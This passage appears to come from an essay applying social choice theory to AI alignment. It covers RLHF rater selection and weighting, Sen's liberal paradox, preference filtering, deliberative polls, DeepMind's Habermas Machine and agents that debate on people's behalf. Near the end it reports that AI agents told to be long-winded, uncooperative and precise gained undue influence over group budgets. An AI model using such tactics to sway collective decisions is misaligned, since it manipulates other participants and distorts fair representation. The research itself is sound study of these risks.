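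Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that those who can't represent themselves should keep their share of power and have trustees exercise it. They would spread future generations' share over the whole electorate. This gives future people no separate representation, so it helps them only if present voters care about them. Trustees don't solve the problem of AIs being copied, because the AIs' share would still depend on the number of copies.

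Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that people can change a society's values by changing who belongs to it. In the extreme case, an AI that followed the values of everyone now alive would reward a group for killing its opponents. Baum sees such problems as a reason to consider giving an AI a fixed ethical view, but acknowledges that whoever picks that view also has to decide whether future people, animals and AIs matter.

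### Raters as an electorate

When developers train a model on human feedback, their choice of whom to recruit determines whose preferences count. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the researchers behind InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, said their raters did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), common ways of collecting feedback may favour researchers, AI enthusiasts and people from industrialised countries.

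Raters also differ in how much they contribute. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median participant completed 26 conversations and the most active completed 249. If a developer counts every conversation equally, the most active participant has almost ten times the median participant's weight, whether or not they have more at stake.

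Differences in how many comparisons raters submit can reverse a majority. Suppose 60 raters prefer one answer and 40 prefer another, but each of the 40 submits twice as many comparisons. The minority's answer then wins 57% of the comparisons. Giving each rater the same total weight corrects this. Developers can also give more weight to groups with too few raters, but no weighting can represent a group that has no raters. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters with the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect or delegate to raters who speak for them.

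*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' content moderation judgments with those of different groups of people. On three of its datasets, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The comparison doesn't show that recruitment caused the gap, since models also learn from text, and some groups write more of that text than others.

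### Prude, Lewd and the book

Some decisions arguably belong to one person, even if the group represents everybody else well. Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), which contains the theorem Mishra applied to RLHF, shows that even two such decisions can conflict with the Pareto principle. In Sen's example, two men, Prude and Lewd, have preferences about who reads *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, then nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, then to read it himself, then Lewd to read it. If each man decides whether he reads it, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the ranking forms a cycle.

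Sen's proof doesn't use independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so giving up that condition doesn't avoid his impossibility result. The Borda count, which violates IIA, gives 3 points to Prude reading the book, 2 to nobody reading it and 1 to Lewd reading it, so Prude has to read a book he would rather not read.

Sen himself was inclined to restrict the Pareto principle. If society disregards what each man wants the other to read, their agreement no longer counts, and the best outcome is that Lewd reads the book. The drawback is that both men would prefer a different outcome.

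Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people sometimes waive their rights. If Prude refuses the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes less than reading it himself. Prude therefore has reason to waive his right, and he reads the book. This removes the cycle, but it treats a right as waived whenever waiving it would benefit its owner, without asking the owner. Sen also objected that somebody would have to check that Prude was reading.

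In Nozick's account, people exercise their rights first, and society ranks only the options that remain. In a related approach, Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) treat a right as a permitted move in a game. Suppose Lewd and Prude each have a copy of the book. Reading it is worth 1 to Lewd and −1 to Prude. Lewd also gains 2 if Prude reads, and Prude loses 2 if Lewd reads. Each cell gives Lewd's utility and then Prude's.

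| | Lewd reads | Lewd doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | 3, −3 | 2, −1 |
| Prude doesn't | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

Lewd does better by reading and Prude by not reading, whatever the other does. They end up with payoffs of (1, −2), although both prefer (2, −1). This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so treating rights as moves in a game doesn't reconcile rights with the Pareto principle.

The game view describes some rights better. Suppose Ana wants her shirt to match Ben's, and Ben wants his to differ from hers. If a right means that a person's preference decides between any two outcomes that differ only in their own shirt, every combination of colours violates somebody's right. Ben would rather change if the shirts match, and Ana would if they don't. Yet nobody has interfered with either of them. On the game view, both exercise their rights by choosing their own shirts.

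Sen replied that society still has to decide which moves to permit, and can't do so without looking at their consequences. Whether people may smoke in an office, for example, depends on who else has to breathe the smoke.

One way to decide is to look at who has a stake. For Brighouse and Fleurbaey, a matter is private when only one person has a stake in it, and that person gets all the power. This depends on their not counting strong feelings as stakes. If the numbers in the table set the weights, the outcome in which only Prude reads would have the highest total and would win every weighted vote. If the only stakes are effects on how well each man's life goes, and neither man's reading harms the other, each decides whether to read his own copy.

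By the same test, users should decide how an assistant discusses their own diet or faith, even if most other users disapprove. A request for a neighbour's medical history is different, because the neighbour has a stake in the answer and isn't part of the conversation.

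## Which preferences count: filtering and deliberation

Even a group with the right members may have preferences that a decision shouldn't reflect. Suppose 1,000 users would each gain 0.1 units of welfare from a song that mocks a classmate, and the classmate would lose 50. The gains total 100, so under a utilitarian rule the assistant should write the song. An aggregation rule also counts preferences that rest on false beliefs or low expectations. Several philosophers and economists have therefore proposed filtering preferences before combining them.

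### Four filters

Harsanyi wanted to leave out *antisocial preferences*, which come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards a sadist is no reason to help him hurt someone. In the example, this removes the 1,000 gains and leaves only the classmate's loss. But if the song were about a head teacher who treats pupils unfairly, some users might want it out of spite and others as a protest, and their rankings would look the same.

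In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting *external preferences*, which are about what other people should have or do. Suppose 50 residents want a theatre to go to, 40 want a pool to swim in, and another 20 would use neither but want the pool because they admire swimmers. The pool wins by 60 to 50, because half the swimmers in effect get a second vote. Without the 20, the theatre wins by 50 to 40. Sen favoured a filter of this kind in the case of Lewd and Prude. However, the filter also discards generous preferences, such as the votes of people who support a ramp for wheelchair users but wouldn't use it themselves.

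Harsanyi proposed counting the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer an assistant that recommends antibiotics for colds because they think antibiotics kill the cold virus. They want to get well, so correcting the mistake serves their own aim, and most would probably welcome it. Harsanyi's filter is less convincing when the facts are disputed, or when learning them would change what a person wants in life.

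The political theorist Jon Elster studied *adaptive preferences*, which people form by giving up on what they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen similarly argued that people in lasting poverty may learn to want little. Suppose users who have never been able to see a doctor rate a vague medical answer 8 out of 10, and users with good healthcare rate it 4. A developer who gave priority to the less satisfied group would improve the answers for people who already have doctors. Giving the first group more facts may not change its ratings, because it may already know exactly how little it gets. Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do and be, not only at how satisfied they are. This can be condescending, since some people choose a modest life deliberately and would resent hearing that their contentment doesn't count.

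### Whoever filters can decide the outcome

A common alternative is to count every preference but protect people with rights. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, calls this retreat premature. He argues that people's preferences involve much more than a ranking, and that we should try to "launder" the dirty ones before discarding them. *Actual Preferences, Actual People* (1991) suggests a reason to launder preferences. Wants matter morally only because they belong to people, and utilitarians should care how those people's lives go.

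Filtering preferences can give a developer as much power over the outcome as a dictator has. Among the original 100 users, setting out both sides (B) is the Condorcet winner. A developer might exclude the 40 who want a verdict (A), on the grounds that they overestimate the model's judgment. Declining (C) then beats B by 35 to 25 and beats A unanimously. Or the developer might exclude the 35 who want the assistant to decline, on the grounds that their real concern is what it tells other people. A then beats both rivals by 40 to 25. Both filters sound respectable, so a developer who had seen the rankings could choose the one that produced the result they preferred.

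Leaving preferences unfiltered isn't neutral either, as the classmate would point out. A developer can limit its own discretion by publishing the filter before collecting any preferences. Rights also have a practical advantage that counts against Goodin's view, because a developer can enforce a ban on mocking private individuals without working out why anybody wants the song.

### Preferences as the wrong target

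Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that developers shouldn't align AI systems with preferences at all, filtered or not. Their case has three main steps:

1. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and the preferences change over time. If someone's preferences shift without becoming better informed, the preferences themselves can't settle which version an assistant should serve.
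2. Raters in RLHF mostly don't report what they personally want. They judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, so their choices are evidence about a standard.
3. Developers should therefore align each system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake should help negotiate them.

One of their examples concerns a model that can write copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy having one, but whether it should exist also depends on legal and moral considerations, and copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't notice a demeaning stereotype, a majority vote trains the model to repeat it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to raters from the groups most exposed to the harm.

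The second step is persuasive, and it makes the wording of the question put to raters an important choice. The argument is less successful as a way to avoid social choice, because the 100 users disagree about what a good assistant does with a contested question, and somebody still has to combine their judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people will agree on a few norms more easily than on a scale for comparing all outcomes. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, those who disagree can use different systems. Developers could also use norms that people *would* agree to, but this has the same problem as the hypothetical bargains discussed earlier, which depend on what happens if the talks fail.

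### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

People can also filter their own preferences by discussing them. They may learn that they were wrong about a fact, or find that they can't defend a spiteful demand in front of others. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, argued that discussion can also help create conditions under which the impossibility theorems no longer apply. One of these is single-peakedness, which rules out majority cycles.

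Discussion could bring this about through *meta-agreement*, which is agreement about what the issue is without agreement on the answer. People discussing energy, for example, may come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. If everyone judges the options by that trade-off, their preferences will tend to be single-peaked.

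A small change in preferences can remove the cycle among the 100 users. The 35 who want the assistant to decline (C) rank a verdict (A) second and both sides (B) last. Suppose discussion leads 26 of them to see B as the middle course and rank it second. B then beats A by 51 to 49 and C by 65 to 35, which ends the cycle without changing anyone's first choice.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea with nine *deliberative polls*. Researchers interview a random sample of people and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then spend a weekend in moderated small groups, question panels of experts and policymakers, and answer the same interview questions again at the end. Each poll had between 132 and 343 participants. Across the nine polls, participants ranked three to five options for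 each of thirteen issues, from electricity supply in Texas to an Australian republic.

List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit one line. For the 100 users, this share is 75% in the cycle and 91% after the 26 change their minds.

| Public attention to the issue beforehand | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | 63% |
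| Moderate | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the share tends to be higher when there are fewer options. The biggest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property tax revenue, where the options had an obvious order from no sharing to compulsory sharing. Agreement on first choices, however, fell on average and rose on only four of the thirteen issues.

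The data suggest that the rise was not entirely due to participants copying ready-made rankings from politicians they liked, a sceptical explanation that List and colleagues trace to Aldred's 2004 comment on Dryzek and List. Where the polls tested factual knowledge, the share rose by an average of 14.7 percentage points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5.2 among the rest. In New Haven, half the participants discussed tax sharing first and half discussed it second, and in each half most or all of the rise came around the time of that discussion.

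These results are encouraging, but every issue had a Condorcet winner before the discussions began, so the polls didn't remove a cycle that would have left a group without one. Discussion also made no overall difference on the issues that had already received the most attention. Many of the issues on which people want to control what an assistant says have already received a lot of attention.

### When discussion makes things worse

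In Rafiee Rad and Roy's *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021), simulated people start with random rankings of three options and take turns announcing them. After each announcement, the listeners move towards the speaker's ranking by an amount that depends on how much weight they give their own opinion. Discussion tended to bring the rankings closer to a version of single-peakedness that allows for ties. But when people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create irrational group preferences instead of eliminating them.

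The simulated people start with random rankings, an assumption that also overstates how often elections produce cycles, and they exchange rankings without giving reasons. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, replicated some of the results and concluded that the model doesn't capture meta-agreement. The model therefore shows what can go wrong in stubborn groups, and doesn't contradict the polls, in which moderators and briefing materials encouraged people to listen.

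The order of speakers also matters. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy used a similar model with groups of 3 to 99. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was at least as close to the group's final ranking as anyone else's in 35–37% of simulations, compared with about 8% for an ordinary participant. A chair who decides who speaks first may therefore have a power similar to agenda control.

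### The Habermas Machine

Weekends with moderators and experts are expensive, so researchers at Google DeepMind built a language-model mediator. They named it the *Habermas Machine*, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and published their tests of it in *Science* in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group, usually of five people, writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
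2. One model writes a number of candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. Schulze's method combines the predicted rankings and selects the winners.
5. The participants rank the leading statements and criticise the one that comes first. The machine writes new candidates in response, holds another simulated election, and the participants vote again.

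Schulze's method suits this task because it is independent of clones. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The machine searches for a single statement that the whole group can endorse, whereas generative social choice produces several statements for different parts of a group.

The tests involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were untrained people from the same pool as the participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. The machine's clearer advantage was speed, since it took seconds and the mediators took minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards.

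The first round of statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. The statements written after the round of criticism gave minority opinions more than proportional weight, perhaps because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. That is a fault if the group wants a proportional summary, but not if it wants a text that as few people as possible reject.

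Palomo Hernández (2025) objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine's design overvalues agreement, confines people to an individual and private space, and limits them to producing and evaluating opinions. The deliberative polls support the first objection, because participants came to understand their disagreement better without reducing it. But a group that needs a joint statement can fairly reply that it has to agree on some text.

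According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different worry, that participants may trust the machine because they think it is objective, without understanding that its designers chose the ranking method and tuned the models. If so, participants' approval is weaker evidence that the process was fair.

Tessler and colleagues, several of whom helped to build the machine, are fairly cautious in their later assessment. They hope that such tools can ease the conflict between mass participation, equality and thoughtful discussion, but say that much technical and empirical work remains. The voting rule is open to inspection, and a developer could change it to give minorities more influence. The predicted rankings are a bigger problem. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English,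 and the machine would then in effect cast the wrong votes for them.

### Agents that deliberate for people

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write and vote. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that interview a person and then debate on that person's behalf.

The researchers began with 1,000 debates in which agents representing invented people wrote a policy on swarms of AI agents. Every debate ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and the invented people were easily satisfied with the text. The researchers therefore switched to dividing a budget between four priorities, where more money for one means less for another. This is also a reason for caution about the Habermas Machine, since people can approve a general statement without having settled their conflict.

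In the main study, 746 Americans each tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety.

| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Talked to an agent, which then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Talked to one model, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that pluralistic agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a separate questionnaire, and on the ratings in the table the agents closed only about half the satisfaction gap. Each participant was also the only real person in the process, so "direct discussion" meant a discussion with machines. When the researchers asked participants to compare the agents with a discussion among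 humans, opinions split evenly.

Participants still reconsidered their preferences when an agent spoke for them in the discussion. They changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4 when they took part themselves. The study didn't establish whether the new preferences were better informed.

In a separate experiment on what gives an agent influence, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 debates with simulated people, varied the agents' instructions at random, and compared each final budget with what each simulated person had wanted. Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Telling them to be more analytical made no significant difference. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least. Speaking later also increased their influence, the reverse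 of the result for simulated people who exchange rankings. The difference may arise because a separate AI writer kept redrafting the budget during the debate.

People could therefore gain influence without lying about what they want, by telling their agents to be long-winded and stubborn. In the study, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but they haven't tested it. Compared with other participants, those with less cooperative agents also liked being represented more, relative to joining the debate themselves, so users may well choose stubborn agents if they can.
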